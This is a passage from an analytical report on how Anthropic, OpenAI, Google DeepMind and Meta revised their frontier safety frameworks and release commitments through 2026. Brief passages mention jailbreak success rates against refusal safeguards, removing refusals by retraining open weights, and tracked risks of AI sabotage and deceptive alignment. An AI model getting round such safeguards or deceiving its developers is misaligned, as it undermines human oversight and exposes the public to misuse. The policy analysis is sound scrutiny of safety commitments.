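Anthropic's next step was much more significant than the exception. It could not show that its new model was below the threshold for helping people make chemical and biological weapons, so it applied ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, including classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. It could have used that uncertainty as an excuse to avoid the expense. The episode is therefore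 close to a case of a promise being triggered and kept, although Anthropic had narrowed one of the requirements beforehand and later described the costs as reasonable.

### What Anthropic dropped, kept and added

By early 2026 Anthropic was close to another threshold, "AI R&D-4", which a model would reach if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. On 10 February it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to identify the main risks of the model pursuing its own aims and explain how it had reduced them. It published a report on such risks anyway. On 24 February it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which had no AI R&D-4 threshold.

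| Part of the policy | Before | In version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would pause if it lacked the required safeguards | Dropped as a general commitment |
| Future levels | Safeguards for two levels ahead, though Anthropic never clearly defined ASL-4 | Dropped |
| Protecting weights from theft by governments | A duty on Anthropic once its models were capable enough | Only a recommendation to the whole industry |
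| Automation of AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one being AI R&D-4 | Only the higher one |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Kept |
| Risk Reports | None | Added, every three to six months |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | None | Added, as a list of public goals that do not bind the company |

Williams and Freund, who compared the versions for the research organisation GovAI, also found that Anthropic added sabotage by AI systems to the risks its framework covers and removed nuclear and radiological weapons without explaining why.

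Anthropic must explain in its Risk Reports why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their dangers. It must disclose when a model poses significant risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from rivals' models. The reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, which can be dangerous before any release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on how the company had changed its thresholds since the previous report. This is more than most developers disclose. But reporting high risk would not by itself stop a release, and Williams and Freund doubt that it would alarm the public as much as a pause would.

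The Roadmap is meant to keep up the pressure to prepare that Karnofsky valued in the old policy, and there is some evidence that it works. One goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays people to find jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company had only "moderate confidence" of doing this by January 2027 but finished in October 2026. However, Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, and missing the goal would not have delayed any model.

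### Falling behind, and avoiding bad news

Anthropic gave two main reasons for dropping the pause. It said that careless companies would overtake a careful one that paused alone, and that the prospect of such a damaging pause gave Anthropic a motive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold.

Anthropic could have kept its promise and used its competitor clause if a careless rival got ahead, but it would have had to show that the rival was proceeding dangerously. Under the new policy, doubt about rivals counts in favour of continuing instead of stopping.

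The worry about rivals closely fits the theory of time inconsistency. By 2026 Anthropic had received much of the benefit of its promise. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and the idea had helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. Most of the burden of keeping the promise was still to come. Karnofsky says the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights from governments by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. Anthropic cites a finding by the research institute RAND that the highest standard of weight security is "currently not possible".

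Supporters of early promises can reply that a promise only had to last until a law replaced it, and that the law never came. Anthropic blames slow government action and a political climate that favoured competitiveness. This fairly explains why the plan failed, but METR's original proposal for these policies had already discussed the danger from rivals in 2023 and suggested a competitor clause in response. Anthropic's promise depended on political support, but the company presented it as its own commitment.

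Anthropic's other reason is harder for supporters of early promises to answer, because it describes the easy reinterpretation that the small model of the decision predicted. The evidence was also unclear enough to allow it. Anthropic's models were passing most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished.

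Removing the pause should make the company's reports more informative. In the earlier example, with danger scores from 0 to 100, the developer wanted outsiders to believe a score 10 points too low, so it could credibly report only whether the score was above or below 70. Suppose that removing the pause reduces the gap to 2 points. The developer can then credibly report five ranges, with cut-offs at 36, 64, 84 and 96. (At 36, for instance, it wants outsiders to believe 34, which is halfway between 18 and 50, their average estimates for the two neighbouring ranges.) Outsiders learn much more, but a score of 97 no longer triggers a pause, so they benefit from the change only if somebody else, such as a legislator, acts on the information.

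Anthropic could also have kept the pause and let outsiders decide when a model had crossed the threshold. That would have addressed the motive to avoid bad news, but not the danger of being overtaken. The company says that there are no established organisations or procedures for such reviews, and it treats outside review of its Risk Reports as an experiment. Version 3.0 required a review only when a report both covered a model that had crossed the remaining AI research threshold and omitted information readers would need to judge the risk.

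### Whether the policy was ever binding

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says that a long voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies. He hoped companies would try out safeguards that governments could later require of everyone. Governments have since required companies to publish safety frameworks, but in his view they have not come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or pauses. He thinks that if Anthropic stopped alone now, it would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and encourage its competitors. He can imagine circumstances in which stopping alone would be right, but he cannot define them well enough to make a commitment. He also wishes the first version had not looked so much like a unilateral commitment.

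Many people outside Anthropic did get that impression, often from its staff. Besides the conversations Habryka recalls, Mowshowitz quotes a 2023 reply to the critic in which Hubinger called the conditions for pausing "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy stated where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic, argues that the company and its staff used the commitments to dismiss objections, recruit people who worried about safety, and make the case for voluntary promises when governments were more open to regulation.

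Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, concedes part of this. He thinks version 3.0 is an improvement, but says the company's early text and many employees presented the commitments as much more "ironclad" than they proved to be. He calls this poor judgement and criticizes himself for it too. He agrees that the policy played some role in recruitment but disputes the point about regulation, saying the aim was to make a law more likely by showing that such commitments worked.

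Thomas also says staff could read early discussions of something like version 3.0 as far back as January 2025. In the policy's May 2025 edition, Anthropic still called it "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. The board approved the new version only shortly before its release, but outsiders who relied on the promise during the thirteen months between those early discussions and the release did not know that Anthropic was considering dropping it.

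Karnofsky's account of his aims is probably accurate, and Habryka agrees that Karnofsky had described the policy as a weaker commitment than his colleagues did. But one designer's aims do not determine what the company promised. The 2023 text explicitly committed Anthropic to pause, and Anthropic employees defended that reading. The text also let Anthropic revise the policy, so the commitment could bind the company only until its leaders chose to change it.

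Williams and Freund reacted badly to the rewrite at first but warmed to it. They had already thought a real pause unlikely, and they prefer a company that admits its limits to one that leaves a promise in place and then ignores it. Mowshowitz also prefers an open change to a quiet one just before a release. Under the four-way classification, version 3.0 changed the terms before the trigger was reached. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding sceptic, says that AI companies abandon expensive safety promises "as soon as the bill comes due", but Anthropic changed its terms somewhat before that point. The judgement that Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4 is a less clear-cut case, because Anthropic admitted how subjective it was.

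Mowshowitz argues that public anger enforced the policy, so a company that avoids commitments because breaking them angers people has removed the reason to believe it. He expects Anthropic to release its models in almost any circumstances, but has promised to admit he was wrong if it ever accepts a long and costly pause. The delay Anthropic announced in November 2026 is relevant to that prediction.

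### A threshold that keeps moving

Anthropic published four more versions of its policy between April and July 2026. Some of the changes made the policy stricter. In April, for example, Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and veto the choice of reviewers. It also stated more clearly that it could still pause whenever it thought best. In May it revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons to "better track the threat model of concern".

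Anthropic has had the most trouble with its AI research threshold, which it added in October 2024 and had changed four times by July 2026. Under the July version, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also treat the threshold as crossed if AI progress became twice as fast, plausibly because of automation.

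Progress here is growth in computing power multiplied by growth in efficiency. If each grows threefold in a year, progress is ninefold. Doubling that rate means making two such years' progress in one, or 81-fold. In July Anthropic specified that the threshold depends on the overall rate of progress, not on how much AI contributes to it. Suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI tools, but the tools restore it to ninefold. The tools have doubled the rate, since two threefold years make ninefold, but this does not cross the threshold, because progress is no faster than before.

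Anthropic narrowed the definition because it thinks the threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and steady progress may simply continue. That is sensible if acceleration is the only worry, but several other duties now depend on the same threshold, including the outside review of heavily redacted reports and the promises to delay when Anthropic leads or its rivals are careful. The narrower definition makes all of these duties less likely to apply.

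### OpenAI's rewrite of April 2025

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. Fortune reported that the company had previously said it would not release a model with more than a "medium" risk. Under the new version, it could release a model that reached the High threshold if it had sufficiently reduced the danger.

This change was smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to a model's score after OpenAI had added safeguards. OpenAI used to retest the model with its safeguards and look for a lower score. It now calls that approach flawed and assesses each safeguard separately. The new method is better for open weights, because a low score could have depended on refusals that users can remove.

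OpenAI loosened its framework by removing whole categories of risk. It stopped tracking persuasion, where its recent models had already risen to medium risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Under the old rules, a model rated one level higher would have exceeded the limit for release. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that its usage rules would deal with political manipulation. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons, and models' ability to replicate themselves, to a list of subjects for further research. Subjects on that list have no High threshold that could hold up a release.

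In other respects OpenAI made the framework stricter. It began to require written reports on safeguards, and it added protections against a model that acts harmfully on its own, including when the company uses the model only internally. It deleted the "low" and "medium" labels, which it said had played no part in its actual work. The deletion seems to be more than a clarification, because "medium" had marked the highest risk at which OpenAI would release a model.

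OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced "stronger requirements" for reducing severe risks. An outside assessment, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praised the clearer link between tests and safeguards but objected that OpenAI had not said how confident it had to be that the safeguards worked. It concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That seems right for the decision to release a High model, which depends on what OpenAI's leaders consider sufficient.

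The timing resembles that of Anthropic's changes. OpenAI wrote that its models would soon be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm, and three months later it launched ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as High in biology. Both the old and new rules required OpenAI to show that its safeguards were good enough, but the new rules gave it more freedom to choose how to show this.

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it complies with new laws, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework did not specify the safeguards and security needed for a model that reaches the Critical threshold. It says OpenAI must halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate ones, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model got that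 far. As with Anthropic's undefined ASL-4, the strictest promise depended on a standard the company had yet to write. That standard began to matter in practice when OpenAI rated Astra Critical in September 2026.

### Google DeepMind's four versions

Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the commitments in Seoul, and has revised it three times. Its "critical capability levels" are thresholds at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards.

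Google DeepMind's framework originally covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* in AGORA, a database of AI policies. The February 2025 version also covered deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developer's aims, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*. The September 2025 changes mostly clarified the framework, with sharper definitions of the critical levels and more detail on how the company assesses risks and decides whether they are acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025).

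The fourth version of Google DeepMind's framework, dated 17 April 2026, added lower thresholds for "significant" harm, so that the company has to assess a model and respond before severe harm becomes possible. It also raised the recommended security for models that people could misuse. The new standard includes background checks on staff with sensitive access and dedicated teams to look for insider threats. Anthropic, by contrast, had narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025 by excluding sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers.

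The new thresholds are vague, however. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that the company does not explain in practical terms how "significant" harm from chemical or biological weapons differs from "severe" harm. The company also does not say who can block a release. A company could meet such terms by interpreting them generously.

Williams and Freund feared that other developers would copy Anthropic's retreat without adding comparable transparency. Google DeepMind's update, less than two months after Anthropic's, does not really fit that description. The company tightened its security and thresholds, and it still tracks harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion category that OpenAI dropped. But it also began to weigh rivals' models in ordinary release decisions, and it has not adopted anything like Anthropic's Risk Reports.

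### Which terms the companies changed

Companies tightened some terms and loosened others as their models approached the thresholds, so timing alone does not show that a change was a retreat. The choice of terms is more revealing, because Anthropic and OpenAI mainly loosened rules that could have stopped or delayed a model, while adding duties to report on it. Google DeepMind is a partial exception, as its lower thresholds could require safeguards earlier. Some companies have published clearer evidence than others of how close their models were to the thresholds, and the entry in the last column for Google DeepMind in 2026 is inferred from comparable models at OpenAI and Anthropic.

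| Clause | Date changed | Direction | Was a model near the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: self-replication triggers stricter safeguards | October 2024 | Looser | Anthropic said no model had reached a harmful level |
| Anthropic: tests every three months, with a fixed margin | October 2024 | Looser | As above |
| Anthropic: define the next level's tests in advance | March 2025 | Looser | Yes, less than two months before ASL-3 took effect |
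| Anthropic: protect weights from sophisticated insiders | May 2025 | Looser | Yes, days before ASL-3 took effect |
| Anthropic: pause without the required safeguards | February 2026 | Looser | Approaching, with a reasonable chance of crossing within two years |
| Anthropic: AI R&D-4 threshold | February 2026 | Looser | Yes, Anthropic found it hard to rule out |
| Anthropic: Risk Reports and Roadmap | February 2026 | Stricter | Yes |
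| Anthropic: trust can request outside review | April 2026 | Stricter | Yes, for existing biological thresholds |
| Anthropic: meaning of faster AI progress | April and July 2026 | Clarifying, then looser | Unclear |
| OpenAI: no release above "medium" | April 2025 | Partly looser, partly clarifying | Yes, three months before the first model treated as High in biology |
| OpenAI: persuasion as a tracked risk | April 2025 | Looser | Yes, recent models were at "medium" |
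| OpenAI: safeguards against harmful action by the model itself | April 2025 | Stricter | Approaching |
| Google DeepMind: deceptive alignment | February 2025 | Stricter | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind: definitions of critical levels | September 2025 | Clarifying | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind: lower thresholds and stronger security | April 2026 | Stricter | Probably |
| Google DeepMind: rivals' models count in release decisions | April 2026 | Looser | Probably |

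## Meta's commitment from first wording to the release of Muse Spark Open

Meta provides the most direct evidence on promises to withhold weights, because publishing weights was central to its AI strategy when it made such a promise. In February 2025 the company set out in a framework which dangers would keep it from releasing a model. It rewrote that framework at least once and renamed it twice before 15 October 2026, when it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a far stronger model than any it had when it made the promise.

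### "Do not release"

The first version of Meta's framework (Meta, 2025) covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It rated models on three levels by how much they could help with a "threat scenario", a specific route towards a catastrophe. In one scenario, a model breaks into a fully patched company network from start to finish without human help.

- Moderate: the model gives no significant help with any scenario. The heading for this level was "Release".
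- High: the model gives significant help but does not make any scenario possible by itself. The heading was "Do not release".
- Critical: the model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and Meta cannot reduce that risk for the planned release. The heading was "Stop development".

The headings were stricter than the rules beneath them. Meta would add safeguards to a high-risk model to reduce its risk to moderate, and could then release it. "Do not release" therefore applied only until the risk was reduced, as in any if-then commitment. This condition was still demanding for open weights, because the safeguards would have to survive users' attempts to remove them.

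Meta reserved the Critical level for models that were indispensable to an attacker. It reasoned that each scenario contained an essential step towards the catastrophe, so a model that did not uniquely enable that step would leave the attacker still held back by it. This reasoning overlooks models that make several steps easier without being indispensable to any of them. Suppose an attack has three steps, and a group without the model has a 30% chance of completing each one, and so a 2.7% chance of completing all three. If the model raises the chance for each step to 60%, the overall chance rises eightfold, to 21.6%. But the group could have completed every step without the model, so the model does not uniquely enable any of them, and Meta would probably have rated it High rather than Critical under the 2025 rules.

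Meta's framework also included an unusual way to move a model out of the Critical level. If a model seemed to reach that level, Meta would pause development and look for other obstacles that could keep the scenario from leading to catastrophe. If it found any, it would add new scenarios to the framework and rate the model again. This makes some sense, since completing one step of an attack doesn't guarantee completing the rest. But it meant Meta would change the threshold just after learning that a model had crossed it.

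The framework had no numerical limit for "significant" help because Meta thought the science of testing was not yet good enough to support one. Senior executives approved the final rating.

### A rewrite the day before a launch

On 7 April 2026, Meta replaced the first version with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The next day it launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence lab. Meta said the update strengthened its standards and safeguards. The update did strengthen several clauses, but not the headings at High and Critical.

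| Clause | February 2025 | April 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those that match or exceed the most advanced models | Also those likely to be as advanced as a model Meta has already found dangerous without safeguards, and those above a fixed amount of training computation | Stricter |
| Test at High | Significant help with a scenario | Release could "substantially contribute" to a scenario | Little change |
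| Test at Critical | The model would uniquely enable a scenario | As before, or continued development could substantially contribute to one | Stricter |
| Consequence at High | "Do not release" until the risk is moderate | "Deploy with mitigations" once the risk is moderate or lower | Looser heading, similar condition |
| Consequence at Critical | "Stop development" until Meta has identified adequate safeguards | "Develop with Mitigations" once Meta has put safeguards in place and checked them | Looser heading, partly stricter condition |
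| Access to weights | A core research team at High, a few experts at Critical | "Heightened access controls" at both levels | Looser |
| Dangers covered | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Also loss of control over AI systems | Stricter |
| Final decision | "A leadership team" | Named officials | Clearer, but no more independent |
| Published evidence | Model cards and research papers | A preparedness report for each major release | Stricter |

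Meta wrote in its change log that "All thresholds now permit proceeding" if safeguards have reduced the risk enough. This was already more or less true at the High threshold, but employees and journalists could cite the old heading, "Do not release", against the company. The new heading, "Deploy with mitigations", makes release the expected result. Meta did not explain in the log why it had changed the heading, although it promised to justify its changes when it updated the framework.

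The change at Critical is also smaller than it looks from the headings. In the new version, Meta accepts that the security a Critical model needs is incompatible with normal development, because too few people could work on the model. Development could continue only after Meta had put safeguards in place and confirmed that they worked, whereas in 2025 it only had to identify adequate ones. But Meta's table of thresholds requires the risk to be "within acceptable levels", while the accompanying text requires it to be moderate or lower. If Meta wanted to continue development, it could rely on the vaguer phrase.

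In the April version, a model "substantially contributes" to an outcome if it is a material factor, and "uniquely enables" it if it is an essential controlling factor. The model in the three-step example is clearly a material factor. The old High level already covered models that gave significant help, so the change of standard is narrower than Meta presented it. The main effect is at Critical, which now includes a model that could contribute to a catastrophe while Meta is still developing it. A model that becomes dangerous only on release must still uniquely enable a scenario to count as Critical.

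The wider coverage matters more for open weights. Meta's first framework applied only to models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones, so if Meta had fallen behind, it could have argued that its promise did not apply, however dangerous its model was. Muse Spark Open trailed the best closed models and some Chinese open ones when Meta released it, but the April wording makes it much harder to argue that the promise did not apply.

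Meta also introduced a numerical threshold. It gives a model simple hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each, and counts a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. A model that solves 75% of the challenges in any category counts as High until it has gone through more realistic tests, and Meta will not release it in the meantime. A model can reach this threshold even if most of its attempts fail. If every challenge were equally hard and each attempt independent, it would need to succeed in only about 13% of them. To be rated High after the realistic tests, a model might have to get through a well-defended company network without setting off an alarm, or exploit a critical flaw in popular software.

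Meta kept one weak clause in the rewrite. At Critical, it promises to protect a model's weights from theft only as far as this is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". Meta could decide that almost any expensive protection was not commercially practicable. Neither version has that qualification at High, so the promise is weaker for the most dangerous models. But the clause concerns theft and does not loosen the rule on publication.

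The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk make the decisions. They rate each model before safeguards, and the Chief AI Officer must approve any release. Outsiders can hold named people responsible more easily than an unnamed leadership team. But the Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, also leads the development of the models, so he can approve releases that his own work depends on. Employees may report violations confidentially, though their reports also go to Wang and the director. The board oversees compliance, and nobody outside Meta can block a release.

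### Which dangers count as "net new"

Both versions cover a danger only if it meets all four of Meta's criteria.

- Plausible: Meta can trace how the catastrophe would come about and simulate part of the route.
- Catastrophic: the harm would be large, devastating and possibly irreversible.
- Net new: people could not already cause the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with existing tools.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm would follow immediately, or nobody would have a feasible way to prevent it once it began.

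The only criterion Meta changed in substance was "net new". The 2025 version compared a danger with what people could do with "existing tools and resources", which could include AI models already available. If another company published a model that made a certain attack possible, the attack would no longer be new, and Meta could drop it from the framework. The most important tightening in the April version is that it leaves general-purpose AI out of the comparison. A danger now counts if people could not cause it without such AI, regardless of how many dangerous models rivals have released.

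Rivals' models can still affect how Meta measures its own. Meta uses uplift studies, in which one group attempts a task with the new model and a control group attempts it without. In the April version, the control group may use textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of completing a dangerous procedure without AI, 20% with existing models and 22% with Meta's new one. Meta would measure an uplift of two percentage points, compared with 21 if the control group had no AI. Meta could therefore accept that the danger was new and still conclude that its own model hardly contributed to it. Meta also compares models with human experts, and that test doesn't get easier to pass when a rival publishes a stronger model.

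The first criterion also has a drawback, because it keeps a danger outside the framework, however serious, if Meta cannot simulate any part of the route to a catastrophe. Meta handles such risks through its other safety processes, which do not set the same conditions for release.

### Muse Spark stays closed

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, qualified his support for open release well before the rewrite. In July 2025, he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025), but he set no threshold for deciding.

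Even before it launched Muse Spark, Meta planned to release some of its new models openly. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it first wanted to keep some parts proprietary and make sure that an open release would not add new levels of safety risk. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Muse Spark itself would be proprietary, but that Zuckerberg said the Muse family would include new open models.

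Wang later gave a safety reason for keeping Muse Spark closed. He told Bloomberg that tests early in training had shown elevated risks, including biological ones, according to Particle.news' *Meta’s AI Chief Says Open‑Source Playbook Hit a Wall for Frontier Models*. PulseAugur's *Meta AI releases Muse Spark safety report detailing risk assessments* also reports that Meta found elevated chemical and biological risks and added safeguards before the launch. This suggests the model rated High before safeguards, since the framework requires them at that level, although Meta may also add them as a precaution.

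With the safeguards in place, Muse Spark refused 98% of requests on one bioweapons benchmark, according to Fortune (2026). Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) concludes that the company had reduced catastrophic risks to acceptable levels "for release in Meta AI", its hosted assistant. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* rates a version with stronger reasoning as "moderate or lower risk", again on the condition that people use it within Meta AI.

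The condition matters because some of the protection exists only on Meta's servers. As an example of sufficient safeguards against biological misuse, the April framework describes a model that refuses or safely answers at least 80% of dangerous test requests, and at least 40% when the tester uses typical jailbreaks. If each jailbreak attempt had an independent 40% chance of failing, an attacker who tried three times would succeed at least once about 94% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may refuse some requests consistently. Even so, a 40% refusal rate is tolerable only if Meta can notice repeated attempts and close the account.

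Meta had therefore shown, by its own standards, that Muse Spark was safe enough to offer as a service, but not that it would be safe to release for download. The promise required Meta to keep the weights private. Taken alone, this looks like a case in which a model triggered the promise and Meta kept it.

The published report is dated 28 April, twenty days after Meta launched the model. Publishing evidence late does less harm when a model is hosted, because Meta could have withdrawn the model if outsiders had found a serious problem.

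### Weights promised in August

Meta promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 about two months before it announced that the model had passed its safety tests. In August 2026, it said it would release them within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). It also published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model with 30 billion parameters. ICT Business reports that Meta made Glimmer by distillation, training it to imitate Muse Spark 1.2.

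Zuckerberg explained the new direction in an essay published at the same time, *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that people should be able to use superintelligence for their own purposes, and that a balance of power is "the foundation of safety". He considers it a mistake to think AI is so dangerous that only a few institutions should control it, because concentrated power has not led to safe outcomes in the past. If he is right, withholding a model also carries a safety risk, which Meta has to weigh against the danger of misuse.

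This is a serious argument about political power, but it is less convincing for the dangers in Meta's framework, which are by definition immediate or impossible to remedy. If a model helps one group release a deadly pathogen, everyone else having the same model does little good unless they can use it to develop and distribute a defence in time. Zuckerberg's argument is stronger for cyberattacks, because defenders can use a model to find and repair weaknesses in software.

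Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, rejected the whole approach. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes him asking why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable than people, and calling on governments to help bring about a pause. He objects to building superintelligence at all, whether the models are open or closed.

Meta announced the release in advance, which made it harder to conclude that the open version was High. If testers had then found that it was, the company would have had to break a public promise to developers to keep its safety promise. The release took more than nine weeks instead of a few. Extra safety work or ordinary engineering could explain the delay, but Meta gave no reason when it published the weights.

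### What Meta disclosed in October

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it is designed for coding and for long tasks with little supervision. Two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each can run it, so a user doesn't need a data centre or a hosting company that might notice misuse. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this is the model Meta had promised in August.

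Meta wrote that it had evaluated Muse Spark Open under its framework, now called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and that "it met the thresholds our framework requires for release". Meta did not say in the announcement whether the thresholds had changed along with the name. If they had, the model passed a standard that Meta had written within the previous six months, while already planning an open release.

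The verdict is surprising given Muse Spark's history. Meta had found elevated biological risk in the original model and declared it acceptable only within a hosted service. Muse Spark 1.1 outperformed the original across a range of benchmarks, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, and version 1.2 followed. Something must therefore have changed before Meta could judge an open version of 1.2 acceptable.

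Meta may have kept its promise. More thorough testing may have shown that the early warnings were wrong, or Meta may have removed dangerous knowledge from the model in a way that users cannot easily reverse. But Meta would have bent the promise if it counted refusals that users can train away as a safeguard, or if it decided that the model added little to what existing models could do.

The only new safeguard Meta named was "additional safety post-training", which it said it had added because the weights would be public. Post-training teaches a model, after its initial training, how to behave and what to refuse. Meta said its results showed strong safeguards in every category it had measured. But users can undo this training, so good refusal scores are weak evidence that an open model is safe.

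In its April framework, Meta set the right test for this. Before publishing weights, it would train a copy of the model in each dangerous field to find the upper limit of what it could do. It would also assume that attackers could retrain the model to get around its safeguards. OpenAI did essentially this with gpt-oss. Meta did not mention any such training, or any results from it, in the October announcement, so the announcement does not establish whether Meta tested what outsiders could do with the model by retraining it.

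Meta expected people to retrain the model. In the same announcement, it told users they could do so with a tool called TorchTitan, and PyTorch supplied the software on the day of the release. Retraining such a large model takes far more computing power than running it, which would deter many attackers but not a well-equipped team.

Meta published the weights before its full evaluation report, which it said would be "available soon", and referred readers to a model card (a technical summary published with the weights) for detailed results. The delay probably did not breach the April rules, which required Meta to publish a report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment" and update it promptly when a closed model became open. The rule is at fault because it treats open and closed releases alike, although Meta can withdraw only a closed model. Unsloth, a third party, has already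 repackaged Muse Spark Open for people to run on their own computers, so copies would remain available even if Meta deleted its own.

Requiring Meta to publish the full report a few weeks before the weights would have been little burden, since the company had already let its August timetable slip. Outside experts would then have had time to look for signs that Meta had missed something, while the release could still be stopped.

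### The best model is always the closed one

Three days before releasing Muse Spark Open, Meta launched Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full but kept both closed. *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (Meta, 2026) describes them as the company's most capable models to date. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Wang gave security and performance as the reasons for keeping them closed. "Security" could mean protecting the public from misuse or protecting Meta's technology from rivals. "Performance" is not obviously a safety reason, unless Meta meant that a stronger model is more dangerous.

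| Date in 2026 | Model | Weights | What Meta said |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Withheld | Early tests showed elevated risks |
| August | Muse Glimmer | Published | People should have wide access to AI |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Undecided | Nothing about whether it would publish them |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Withheld | Security and performance |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open (version 1.2) | Published | The model met the thresholds for release |

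Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta had said nothing about version 1.3. So by the time Meta published version 1.2, it had two newer generations that it could keep for itself.

Commercial interests explain this pattern well. Meta once had little to lose by giving its models away, because it made its money from advertising. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that releasing Llama, its earlier family of open models, did not undercut the company's revenue, according to *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, the company Wang had founded, and began a much more expensive effort to catch up with its rivals. In July 2026 it started selling access to its models for the first time, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, so publishing its best model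 would now give competitors for free what it was trying to sell.

An older model is different because it earns less and can still attract developers. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* attributes the return to open weights to the rising cost of running AI and to businesses' desire to control the models they use. The licences also suggest that Meta was protecting its revenue. It released Glimmer under a permissive standard licence but attached commercial restrictions to Muse Spark Open. Those restrictions may matter to a large company that wants to build a product on the model, but they would not stop a terrorist from using it.

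A company that cared only about safety might behave in much the same way, keeping its most dangerous model closed and publishing older ones once it understood them better. Meta's most capable model is likely to be both its most valuable and its most dangerous, so outsiders cannot tell from the decision to withhold Muse Wonder whether commercial value or safety mattered more. They would need a case where the two conflict. If Meta withheld an outdated model because it was still dangerous, that would be good evidence that the threshold influenced its decisions. Muse Spark Open could have been such a case, since it was two generations old and its model family had raised biological concerns, but Meta published it.

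Meta can sell access to Muse Wonder, so keeping that model closed is weak evidence of restraint. Muse Spark Open was a harder test of the promise, because Meta had announced the release, wanted developers to adopt its models and had less to lose from giving this one away.

### Kept in April, unclear in October

Meta's decisions fall into different categories. In April 2026 it changed the terms, dropping the words "Do not release" a day before launching a model that they probably would have covered. The timing is suspicious, but Meta also made the conditions for open release stricter in other ways. Its decision to keep Muse Spark closed fits "triggered and kept", although Meta also had a commercial reason for doing so.

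The October release could be classed as either "never triggered" or "triggered and bent". Meta's announcement includes no results comparable to those OpenAI published for its fine-tuned copies of gpt-oss, and the biological warnings about the first Muse Spark make "never triggered" harder to accept. Test results from a copy that Meta had trained to be as dangerous as possible in biology, judged against the April 2026 thresholds, would largely settle the question.

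## When developers held models back

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed or gave up something valuable for safety reasons. These decisions are the best evidence against the view that companies drop their safety promises once a release is worth a lot. In one case, OpenAI acted on a danger threshold it had written in advance. But both companies sell access to these models and keep the weights private, so they could delay a release without giving it up for good.

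### Astra and the Critical threshold

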